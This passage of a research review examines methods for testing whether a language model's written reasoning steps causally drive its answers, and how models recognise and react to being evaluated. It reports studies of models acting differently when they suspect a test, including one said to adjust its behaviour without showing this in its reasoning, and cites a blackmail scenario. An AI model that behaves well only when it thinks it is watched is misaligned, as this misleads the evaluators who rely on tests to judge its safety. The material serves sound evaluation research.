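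The *Shapley value*, which *Thought Anchors* lists among earlier methods for scoring reasoning steps, is one way to divide the credit. It averages what a step adds over every possible order of the steps. The closing day adds 79 plans if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its average is 40. The short morning's average is 41, and the two averages add up to all 81 plans.

Testing combinations of sentences soon takes a lot of computation. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, and a chain of that length has 10,296 pairs and many more groups of three. An evaluator interested in one consideration can avoid most of this computation by grouping the sentences that state it, removing the whole group, and then removing the rival reasons too.

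This problem came up in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, which examined maths solutions by five models. Removing a single step often had no measurable effect, so the researchers removed many. They deleted steps one after another, appended a phrase that made the model answer at once, and kept a deletion only if at least four of five answers were still right and the remaining text was still reasonably probable for the model. The second condition guards against answers that change only because the text has become strange.

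When the researchers deleted steps in an order set by a measure of influence taken from inside the model, the surviving steps made up 18 to 31% of the text the model needed to reach the answer. When they deleted steps in random order, 22 to 33% survived. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text and ranked the steps, 31 to 43% survived. These differences suggest that whether a step is necessary depends on which other steps have already been deleted. If every solution had one fixed set of indispensable steps, the order of deletion would make no difference except through random error.

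That also affects what we can conclude from a pruned chain. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, applied the score from Yu and colleagues to ten questions. When they removed the low-scoring steps, the average rose from 0.41 to 0.88 and the lowest value rose from 0.21 to 0.67. They conclude that the original reasoning contained many dispensable steps.

Part of this rise comes from the method, since dropping the lowest scores raises the average of any list. Another part may come from overdetermination. If the evaluator prunes the short morning from the Paris example, the number of plans lost by deleting the closing day rises from 1 to 79, though the sentence about the closing day hasn't changed. Scoring the surviving steps before and after pruning would separate these two effects. The results show that many steps were dispensable given the others,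 but a low score doesn't mean that a step had nothing to contribute.

How many steps are redundant also depends on the problem. Yu and colleagues used one of their replacement methods to cut solutions to grade-school maths problems from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On competition problems, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. Their procedure uses the known answers, so the gain in accuracy isn't evidence that shorter reasoning works better.

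### Steps that set the course

A step can matter a lot when the model writes it but hardly at all once the rest of the reasoning is written. In one solution that *Thought Anchors* analyses, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts with a shortcut, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count.

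The researchers had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from each sentence. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, the model switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model then identified the conflict with its earlier count of 20, checked its arithmetic and found the leading zero.

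Forcing the model to answer right after the thirteenth sentence does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the sentence only introduces the calculation, which the model has not yet done. Deleting the sentence from the finished solution would probably not reveal it either, since the calculation it led to would still be there. Only regenerating the rest of the solution shows that it depended on the decision to do the calculation.

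The same contrast appeared across all 20 solutions, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard problems. Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, but plans and expressions of doubt mattered more with resampling. These results are compatible because the model needs the calculation to reach the answer, but will nearly always do it once it has a plan.

These scores may be too low for some sentences, because some replacements counted as different may have kept much of the original meaning. The researchers counted a replacement as different if its similarity to the original was below the median for all pairs of sentences, about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical. As a check, they also blocked the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured how later sentences changed. The results of the two methods correlated positively for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average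 correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

Writing "Wait" may change the outcome while the answer is still open but do almost nothing afterwards. *Thought Anchors* considered only sentences written before the model had settled on an answer. That could explain why the importance of doubt seems to conflict with what Chen and colleagues found when DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, checked answers they had already given. R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format, while QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

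Late doubts may still be useful, though. In 62 cases where a model had failed to correct its mistake, Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning off after the first wrong answer and told the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model then answered correctly in 43 of them. They tried this only on wrong answers, so we don't know how many right answers the same instruction would have made wrong.

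When the content of a removed sentence keeps reappearing in regenerated text, excluding those continuations creates a selection problem. In the blackmail scenario, ordinary resampling gave all types of sentence about the same importance. When Macar and colleagues counted only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared, sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher than the others. But a continuation that never mentions threatening anyone is unlikely to end in a threat, so some of the plans' importance may come from selecting continuations that had already turned away from blackmail, rather than from removing the sentence.

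An answer can also depend on many steps that each have too little influence for any test of single steps to detect. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint it didn't mention, and moved it into a prompt without the hint. The bias towards the hinted answer usually built up gradually over many sentences.

### Changing the activations beneath a step

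Patching leaves the written words unchanged, so it avoids contradictions in the text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) used it on puzzles with invented names. A puzzle might state that the mentor of Dax is Grunkum and the neighbour of Grunkum is Velpo, and ask for the neighbour of Dax's mentor. The model has to write "Grunkum" as its first step and then answer "Velpo".

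For each step, the researchers prepared a second version of the puzzle with one fact changed, for example making Dax's mentor Tarvo instead of Grunkum. The original puzzle also stated who Tarvo's neighbour was. The researchers copied the activations from where the model wrote "Tarvo" in the second version to where it had written "Grunkum" in the original. If the model then named Tarvo's neighbour, it had used the content of the step. They counted any other new answer only as a disruption.

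The puzzles had two to six steps, and the researchers used only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the required format. The table gives the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that changed to the predicted one.

| Intervention | Changed to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patching the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patching the same activations into a random other position | 11.3% |
| Patching the fact in the prompt and regenerating all the reasoning | 83% |
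| Editing the name in the text and letting the model continue | 88.2% |

Patching at a random position is a control, like matched filler. It shows how often the foreign activations produce the new answer regardless of where they are inserted. The gap of about 66 points is strong evidence that the model uses the steps it has written. The facts that led to the original answer were still in the prompt, so the model could have derived that answer again, but it usually gave the one that matched the altered step.

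Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps. On the same items, 111 answers changed only under text editing and 14 only under patching. These figures fit just as well with patching understating that reliance. Even patching the underlying fact worked in only 83% of cases, so patching misses some real dependence. The researchers also replaced the activations at one layer, the eighth of 36, so the model could still get the original name from the layers below when processing later text. The true figure could lie at either end of the range or anywhere between.

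The smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed to the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases overall, with the rate falling from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's answers depend less on its written steps as problems get harder. But after a patch the model still has to look up the remaining names correctly, and a weak model may make mistakes in doing so. Its score for text editing stayed only 9 to 19 points higher, so that score must have fallen too. Counting how often the model finishes a six-step puzzle correctly from a given first step would show how much of the decline comes from such mistakes.

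These puzzles are also a favourable case for written reasoning, because the instructions required every step and each step was the input to the next. A moral concern in a list of eight has no such fixed role, so the 76.9% figure can't be applied to it.

### What readers think caused what

Reading the reasoning and judging which steps mattered would be much quicker than running any of these tests. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote while solving easy maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning clearly changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one.

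Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a piece of reasoning with one sentence marked as the target, and asked which of four earlier sentences changed the target when deleted. Exactly one did. The participants also saw how the new target would begin. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but the most popular answer was right in only 10. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with AI reasoning helped.

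An example from the study shows the difficulty of the participants' task. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

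Deleting the restated fact changed nothing, but this is another case of overdetermination, because the model could still read the 60 metres in the question. Deleting the filler sentence changed what the model wrote next, but it may not have changed the total distance. Levy and colleagues chose problems that the models always solved, and they didn't test whether a deletion changed the final answer. They also had the model pick its most probable token each time, so a tiny shift in probabilities could produce a different sentence and count as a dependency.

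The study is therefore good evidence that people can't predict how deleting one sentence changes the next few words, but weaker evidence that they misjudge which considerations an answer depends on. On Qwen3's reasoning, people scored 20.9%, below chance, perhaps because they picked the sentence with the relevant fact when the same fact was available to the model elsewhere. To test the broader claim, Levy and colleagues could remove every statement of a consideration, resample the answer, and ask people which removal changed it most.

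An AI reader may not do much better. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro by showing it whole solutions and asking whether a given step was removable. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on the activations of the model that did the reasoning reached about 80%, without access to later steps. The test left out steps of middling importance, so both figures would probably be lower if every step were included.

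## Awareness of being tested

Researchers have asked all three questions about the consideration "this may be a test". If a model refuses a harmful request only because it suspects a test, it may help a real user who asks for the same thing, and the test would then overstate the model's safety.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It is *verbalized* if the model states it, for example by writing "Maybe this is a test?", and *unverbalized* if it shows only in the model's activations or behaviour.

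### How often models mention a test

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and generated three outputs per prompt. GPT-5.4 scored each output from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). For every model, at least 93.9% of outputs scored 0. Nearly all the rest scored 1, for weak or ambiguous signs of awareness, and at most 0.2% of any model's outputs scored higher.

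Gema and colleagues also found low rates. In 11 of their 15 models, fewer than 5% of the chains of thought in any condition treated the conversation as a test.

Other prompts produce far more mentions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) counts two kinds of mention in Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning, and the table shows the percentage of responses with each.

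| Prompts | Suspects that the user is evaluating it | Notes that this looks like a test question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| SG-Bench (harmful requests worded to get around safety training) | 29.5 | 6.0 |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 9.5 | 7.5 |

WildChat, in the last row, isn't a test, yet the model suspected an evaluation in 9.5% of those conversations, only 4.5 points less often than on HarmBench. Some WildChat users do try to trick models, so these suspicions weren't all mistaken. Still, a rate measured only on test prompts can't show whether a model recognises tests or is just as suspicious of ordinary conversations.

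The prompt may also lead a model to suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found that most open models almost never verbalized awareness of being tested. Even capable models stopped verbalizing it when the researchers removed metacognitive instructions, which concern the model's own thinking, from the system prompt.

Training also affects how often a model shows awareness of being tested. In Heidari and colleagues' tests of Olmo3-32B, 0.9% of outputs showed any sign of it before the model learned to follow instructions, 3.4% after it learned from example answers, and 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

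Summaries of the reasoning leave out some mentions of being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning with the summaries on one set of prompts. A judge found clear awareness of being tested in 5.1% of the raw reasoning and 2.6% of the summaries, so a count based on summaries would have missed about half the cases.

### Signs of awareness inside the model

Heidari and colleagues also built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They averaged the difference in activations between the two prompts across all pairs to get a direction. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activation lies along that direction.

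They measured the probe's accuracy by *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7 at separating MASK prompts from WildChat conversations. This somewhat overstates the probe's accuracy, because they chose the best layer after seeing the results for all of them. Some layers in the Olmo models scored below 0.5.

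The probe's scores barely predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models it peaked lower than the correlation for a random direction.

But the correlation could never have been high. Let p be the share of outputs with a score above 0. If the judge gave all of those the same score and the probe ranked every one of them above the rest, the rank correlation would be

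√(3p(1 − p))

That comes to 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where p is 6.1%, but only 0.07 for Nemotron, where p is 0.17%. All the prompts in this comparison also came from one benchmark, so they didn't include the contrast that the probe separates best. The result shows that the probe predicts mentions poorly on these prompts, but it is only weak evidence that recognition and verbalization are unrelated.

A probe may also be detecting the layout of benchmark questions, much as the probes in the car wash studies may have relied on wording. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reported that probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct worked on new test and deployment prompts, and took this as evidence that models internally represent the difference between testing and deployment. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, objects that most datasets pair tests with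 a rigid format and real use with free-form chat.

To separate the two, Devbunova had another model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark questions. She used the first lines of dialogues from a benchmark as free-form test prompts. She then trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and chat, and another on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as tests, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

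| Training | Test, benchmark format | Test, free-form | Real use, free-form | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned only the format. The second looks much better, but it may have learned to tell the datasets apart. A single line of dialogue gives a model hardly any reason to suspect a test, yet the second probe flagged every single-line prompt. Devbunova calls these prompts an approximation.

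The objection applies less to Heidari and colleagues' probe, because both prompts in each training pair have the same format. The probe's AUROC could still reflect other differences between an honesty benchmark and ordinary chat. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models rely less on format, but it tested only models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

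### Asking the model whether it is a test

Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts and asked them whether each came from a test or from real use. According to Devbunova, the best models reached an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on 37 smaller open models, using 500 chat transcripts. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that people had scored on these chats. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, but letting it reason first made no reliable difference.

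The best model scored only 0.622 with Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. Gemma2-9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, so the model seems to have been judging the format.

Direct questions can also show the opposite trend from spontaneous mentions. Donnelly and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card in which the UK's AI Security Institute compared two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

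The 45.5% figure needs a false alarm rate for comparison. It also doesn't show that Opus 4.6 recognised those tests while doing the task, because the question raises the possibility of a test.

Ability also includes what a model does when someone tells it that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues added different sentences to 200 harmful requests and gave them to 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%.

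Telling the models that the situation was a test lowered compliance, but telling them it was real also lowered it, to 12.2%. If the models had been acting on the idea of a test, these two statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any statement about the stakes makes models more careful. Added text alone doesn't explain the fall, because a sentence about academic standards left compliance at 18.1%.

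### Switching off the neurons

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested contribution by removing neurons inside the model. A *neuron* here is a single number that the model computes within a layer. The model multiplies it by a fixed vector and adds the result to the activations that later layers use.

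They selected the neurons in four steps:

1. QwQ-32B attempted 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm five times each.
2. GPT-5-mini marked the sentences in which the model suspected a test, such as "the user might be testing".
3. For each of the model's roughly 1.77 million neurons, the researchers computed

   d = (average inside the marked sentences − average in the rest of the same chains) / standard deviation

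4. They ranked the neurons by the size of d, ignoring its sign, and took between 1,000 and 30,000 from the top.

Both sets of text concern the same tasks, because the comparison text is the rest of the same chains. Only 3 of the 147 marked sentences contained an explicit refusal, so the neurons weren't chosen for producing words such as "I can't help".

The researchers then ran the model again with each selected neuron fixed at its average value outside the marked sentences. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, excluding the 50,000 with the largest d. This control serves the same purpose as matched filler.

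They also selected neurons separately in three training stages of OLMo 3. Without intervention, 12.6 to 51.8% of runs mentioned a test across the models and benchmarks in the main experiments. Fixing 5,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the total, reduced this to at most 1.4%. Fixing random neurons had little effect. QwQ's scores on general science, maths and instruction tests didn't fall much, but each test used only about 100 questions.

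The neurons seem to represent more than the word "test". When Feng and colleagues kept the text of the marked sentences fixed and switched off 30,000 selected neurons, a probe's score for testing fell by 4.1, compared with 0.5 for random neurons. But on prompts alone, before the model had written anything, the score fell by 2.0 with the selected neurons and 1.1 with random ones, so more than half of that drop could have come from the general disturbance of switching off neurons.

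Refusals fell too. On AgentHarm, fixing 10,000 neurons lowered QwQ's refusal rate from 31.0% to 22.3%.

### Three routes to a refusal

The neurons could affect refusals in three ways. Fixing them removes the written statement about a test, which the model would otherwise use as context for the rest of its response. It may also weaken the model's unwritten awareness of the test. Finally, the neurons' fixed vectors may point partly in a direction that directly produces refusals.

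Feng and colleagues also took requests from SorryBench, another set of harmful prompts, for which QwQ didn't mention a test either normally or with the neurons fixed. Refusals still fell from 56.5% to 46.4% with 30,000 neurons fixed, compared with 54.5% for random neurons. The first route can't explain this fall because there was no written statement to remove, so the other routes must account for it.

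To isolate the direct route, the researchers first found a *refusal direction* in each layer by subtracting the average activation for requests the model usually accepts from the average for those it usually refuses. Let r be that direction with length 1, and let Δ be the change that fixing the neurons makes to a layer's output. Their modified intervention applies

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ·r) r

This applies the subtraction used in amnesic probing to the change the intervention makes, instead of to the activation. It leaves the layer's output along the refusal direction unchanged and keeps the rest of the intervention. Mentions of a test stayed near zero under both versions.

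Call the refusal rate R<sub>A</sub> for the normal model, R<sub>B</sub> with the neurons fixed, and R<sub>C</sub> with the neurons fixed but the refusal component preserved. Then

R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub> = (R<sub>C</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>) + (R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>C</sub>)

With 10,000 neurons fixed, the three rates on SorryBench were 59.7%, 54.0% and 57.3%. Of the 5.7-point fall, 3.3 points came from the refusal component. The researchers split the other 2.4 points by whether the normal run had mentioned a test. The table gives the shares of the fall, with 95% intervals in brackets.

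| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Runs that had mentioned a test | Runs that hadn't | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The written statement accounts for an estimated 4 to 10% of the fall, and about half comes from the refusal component. The 4 to 10% estimate is meant as an upper limit, because fixing the neurons may also have weakened unwritten awareness in the runs that had mentioned a test.

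However, only 108 of the 1,320 normal runs (8%) mentioned a test, and a mention that rare can't contribute much overall, as with the 20 mentions in 100 Paris plans. In the row for 10,000 neurons, 4% of 5.7 points is about 0.2 points, which works out at a fall of roughly 3 points within those 108 runs, compared with about 2.4 points in the other runs. So removing the statement made little visible difference even in the runs that contained one, but the estimate is too rough to exclude a moderate effect.

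The model refused about 94% of the time when it had mentioned a test and 56.5% of the time in the runs selected for having no mention. The mentions probably came up mostly on requests that the model would have refused anyway, so this large gap likely overstates their effect.

The row for 5,000 neurons is the least reliable. In the runs without mentions, refusals fell by 3.1 points with the selected neurons, but by 1.7 points with random ones, and the breakdown doesn't subtract this control.

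The role of the refusal component is also uncertain. The neurons may have two unrelated functions, one concerned with tests and one with refusing. Or the refusal component may be how recognising a test leads to a refusal, in which case it is part of the effect of awareness. Feng and colleagues' intervention can't distinguish these possibilities, because it either switches off both functions or artificially preserves the refusals.

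Whether the refusal component counts as part of awareness matters if an evaluator wants to correct a safety score. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the score would fall by 5.7 points if it does and by 2.4 points if it doesn't.

### Why steering could not separate the routes

Earlier experiments mostly used *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's activations or subtracts it from them while the model processes text. Researchers typically get the vector from pairs of prompts like those in Heidari and colleagues' probe. If subtracting the vector makes the model refuse less, they infer that awareness of being tested was causing refusals.

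But the vector may overlap with the refusal direction. Suppose it has a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the refusal direction. Subtracting it then removes 2 units of refusal signal, even if the model's awareness of being tested is unchanged, so a change in behaviour doesn't show which part of the vector caused it.

Feng and colleagues' comparison suggests that this is a practical problem. Steering QwQ away from awareness of being tested lowered its refusals on AgentHarm from 31.0% to 23.1%, about as much as fixing 10,000 neurons did. But steering only reduced the rate at which QwQ mentioned being tested from 14.0% to 11.0%, while fixing the neurons reduced it to 1.5%. Since refusals fell by almost the same amount despite this difference, the loss of mentions can't explain both results. This comparison alone doesn't rule out that both interventions affected awareness that the model didn't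 write down.

According to UK AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more than 80% of the time in some scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving, and it behaved worse when Anthropic researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who looked inside the later Claude Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning.

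These results concern much stronger models than QwQ, and worse behaviour under suppression is what evaluators fear, but the results raise the same question about overlap. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four steering methods from Claude's system cards on Kimi-K2.5. Only one, based on the contrast between fiction and reality, changed awareness, and it also changed how harmfully the model behaved. A different vector, based on nudging the model towards awareness, could raise or lower awareness, and it reduced harm at every strength. If awareness alone determined behaviour, raising and lowering it shouldn't both have reduced harm.

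Applying Feng and colleagues' method to a Claude model would help. Anthropic could preserve the component that directly drives harmful behaviour, suppress the rest of the vector, and measure how much of the change remains.

### Models trained to use type hints

Researchers can also train a model so that its output shows when it is treating a task as a test. In Python, a programming language, a *type hint* is an optional note stating what kind of data a piece of code expects. Hua and colleagues trained models on documents stating that evaluators like type hints and ordinary users prefer simpler code. Extra type hints in a test then show that the model is treating it as a test, whether or not it says so.

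Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used resampling to remove every mention of a test that they could detect in two such models. Afterwards, both models still used type hints more often in test contexts than in deployment, a Nemotron model by 7.0 percentage points and a smaller Qwen3.5 model by 65.3 points.

To work out how much the mentions contributed, we need to measure the gap both before and after removing them. UK AISI did this in another Nemotron model. When allowed to reason, the model used type hints in about 70% of coding tasks described as tests and 12% of those described as real use. All of the excess over the original model's rate occurred in responses that explicitly mentioned being tested, so the mentions seemed to explain the whole gap.

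The institute's researcher then resampled those responses until they no longer mentioned a test, with up to 20 attempts each. About half still contained type hints. This implies a rate of around 40% across all tasks, compared with a baseline of 10%. Removing the mentions therefore eliminated about half of the excess.

The other half may have come partly from reasoning that was related to the test but didn't mention it, such as a remark about professional coding standards. When the researcher told the model not to reason, the rate in test contexts was about 25%. On that basis, UK AISI estimates that around 15 of the remaining 30 points came from reasoning of this kind and around 15 needed no written reasoning.

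These models show that unverbalized awareness can affect behaviour, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so in ordinary models. Their training directly linked being tested to adding type hints, which takes no planning. UK AISI's prompts also explicitly told the model that it was being tested, and small changes to the wording often made the effect much weaker.

It is also unclear whether evaluators could detect such awareness from a model's activations. Montoya and colleagues' probes separated test from deployment contexts in code without mentions, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71. In a harder task, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, but not to mention this in its reasoning. None of their methods, including ten probes, reliably predicted from the activations whether the symbol would appear.

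A probe can succeed at the first task by recognising the kind of prompt the model received, but the second requires it to identify how the model interpreted that prompt. But the symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench requests. Telling the model in the prompt that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%.

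### Why some studies find larger effects

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increases covert harmful behaviour and that inserting it reduces such behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues attribute a similar result to Schoen and colleagues, who edited the chain of thought. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite Knecht and colleagues, who found that inserting or removing statements of this awareness had at most small effects in open reasoning models.

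These studies measure different behaviours. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request has little room to refuse more when it suspects a test. Feng and colleagues encountered this limit when they kept the first statement about a test in place and fixed the neurons only afterwards. QwQ refused about 96% of the time without the intervention, which lowered that rate by at most 2.2 points. Covert misbehaviour in a tempting scenario may leave much more room for change.

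*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steered several open models towards and away from awareness of being tested, and the effects also differed between models, in direction as well as size. An average across models can therefore be close to zero even if the effect on each one is large.

A model's compliance may also depend on which kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated statements that the user was testing the model's ability to follow instructions from statements that the user was testing its boundaries. On one safety dataset, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it had written the first kind. This is a correlation, and the request may have influenced both the statement and the decision whether to comply. But if the two kinds of statement do affect compliance in opposite directions, removing both at once could make awareness look irrelevant.

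The effect of a statement about being tested may also depend on where it appears in the reasoning, as it did for expressions of doubt in maths problems. Evaluators who insert or remove these statements should therefore report where in the reasoning they did this, which kind of test the statements mentioned, and how often the model behaved well without them.

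## Running all three tests on one consideration

Most of the studies so far ran one or two of the three tests. The table shows what seven of them did, or what they measured instead.

| Study | Consideration | Availability | Ability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sok and colleagues | A stored fact | Not measured, since the question asks for the fact | Start the reply with the answer's first token | Not measured, since the fact is the answer |
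| *The Model Says Walk* | An unstated constraint | Not measured | State the constraint and compare with filler | Change the fact |
| Cheng and colleagues | Need for a tool | Read the need from activations, not from mentions | Not measured | Compare tool use on questions that do and don't need one |
| Kilov and colleagues | Moral features | Ask for up to five, which is a hint | Not isolated | Not measured |
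| Chen and colleagues | A planted hint | Not applicable | Not separated from contribution | Compare answers with and without the hint |
| Macar and colleagues | A reasoning step | Not measured | Insert the sentence | Replace the sentence and regenerate the rest |
| Heidari and colleagues | "This may be a test" | Have a judge score mentions | Not measured | Steer the activations |

The last entry only partly tests contribution. Steering towards the idea of a test raised the judge's average score by up to about 1.5 points on its 0-to-3 scale. That shows what makes models mention a test, but not whether the idea changes what they do.

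Li, Krishnan and Padman came closest to running all three tests in their study of hidden constraints, but they counted mentions too leniently.

### Six conditions

A complete design needs six conditions. The table applies them to the Paris request, using the invented counts from earlier and some new ones. This time the filler has a larger effect.

| Condition | Runs | Plans that avoid the Louvre | Compare with | What the difference estimates |
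|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 100 | 30 | – | (The 20 runs with a mention give availability) |
| Matched filler | 100 | 40 | Neutral prompt | Effect of adding any sentence |
| Closing day supplied | 100 | 90 | Matched filler | Ability |
| Fact removed (Thursday) | 100 | 5 | Neutral prompt | Contribution of the fact, mentioned or not |
| Mention removed, rest regenerated | 20 | 8 | The same runs as first written (18) | Contribution of the written mention |
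| Mention inserted, rest regenerated | 80 | 64 | The same runs as first written (12) | What a mention would add where the model didn't make one |

Since filler alone yields 40 right plans, the content of the supplied sentence accounts for 50 of the 60 points gained.

Together, the removal and insertion results imply that 18 + 64 = 82 plans would be right if every run mentioned the closing day, and 8 + 12 = 20 if none did. Writing down the closing day therefore raises the score by 62 points on average, but the actual gain is only 10 points because the model mentions the day in just a fifth of its runs. A developer who wanted better plans should work on availability, so that the model mentions the closing day more often.

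The inserted mention should come from the model if possible. Macar and colleagues sample many continuations at the chosen point and keep one that expresses the intended meaning. In their blackmail scenario, these sentences left the nearby text unaffected in 11.4% of cases, compared with 24.5% for handwritten ones. But if the model hardly ever mentions the closing day, finding such a continuation could take hundreds of attempts. A handwritten sentence is then the only practical choice, and it will probably understate the effect.

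Editing the reasoning can also change the answer just by disrupting the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) controls for this by replacing the removed half of a chain of thought with neutral text of the same length, and finds that the content has a modest effect on the model's decisions. A similar control for the Paris request is to replace the sentence about lunch in the same 20 runs. If 17 or 18 plans are still right, disruption doesn't explain the fall to 8 right plans.

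Two further checks test the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that includes a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model, and *positive controls*, which are cases where the experimenter already knows there is an effect. For the null test, the evaluator can run the neutral prompt in two batches and check that the results differ no more than would be expected by chance.

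Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol whenever it believes it is being tested, and this model could serve as a positive control for awareness of being tested. On real users' conversations, the symbol appeared in 14.8% of answers when the system prompt only told the model which model it was, and in 62.1% when the prompt also called the conversation an evaluation. If a procedure gives this model the idea of a test and finds no effect, the procedure isn't sensitive enough.

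### The order of the tests

The neutral prompt comes first, in a fresh conversation, before the model has seen any cue. The conditions that remove or insert mentions edit the transcripts from that prompt, so they have to come last. The filler, supplied and Thursday prompts can run in any order in between.

In experiments on people, measuring a trait before the treatment may prime participants to react differently, while measuring it afterwards may pick up changes that the treatment caused, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) explain in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. With a language model, the evaluator can avoid both problems by using fresh conversations and turning off any memory shared between them.

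The evaluator can still bias the results by adjusting the prompts after seeing some answers. *The Model Says Walk* guarded against this by recording a digital fingerprint of each batch of scenarios before any model answered them.

### How many runs

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a rise from 30% to 40%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and a 5% chance of a false positive if it doesn't. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

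n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4, this gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 runs per condition. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses a similar approximation. With only 100 runs per condition, the chance of detecting the rise is about 32%, so the 10 points the filler seems to add in the example could easily be noise.

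Removing the mention has a large enough effect to detect in fewer runs. The number of right plans in 20 runs fell from 18 to 8, a drop of 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 75. The interval is wide but excludes zero.

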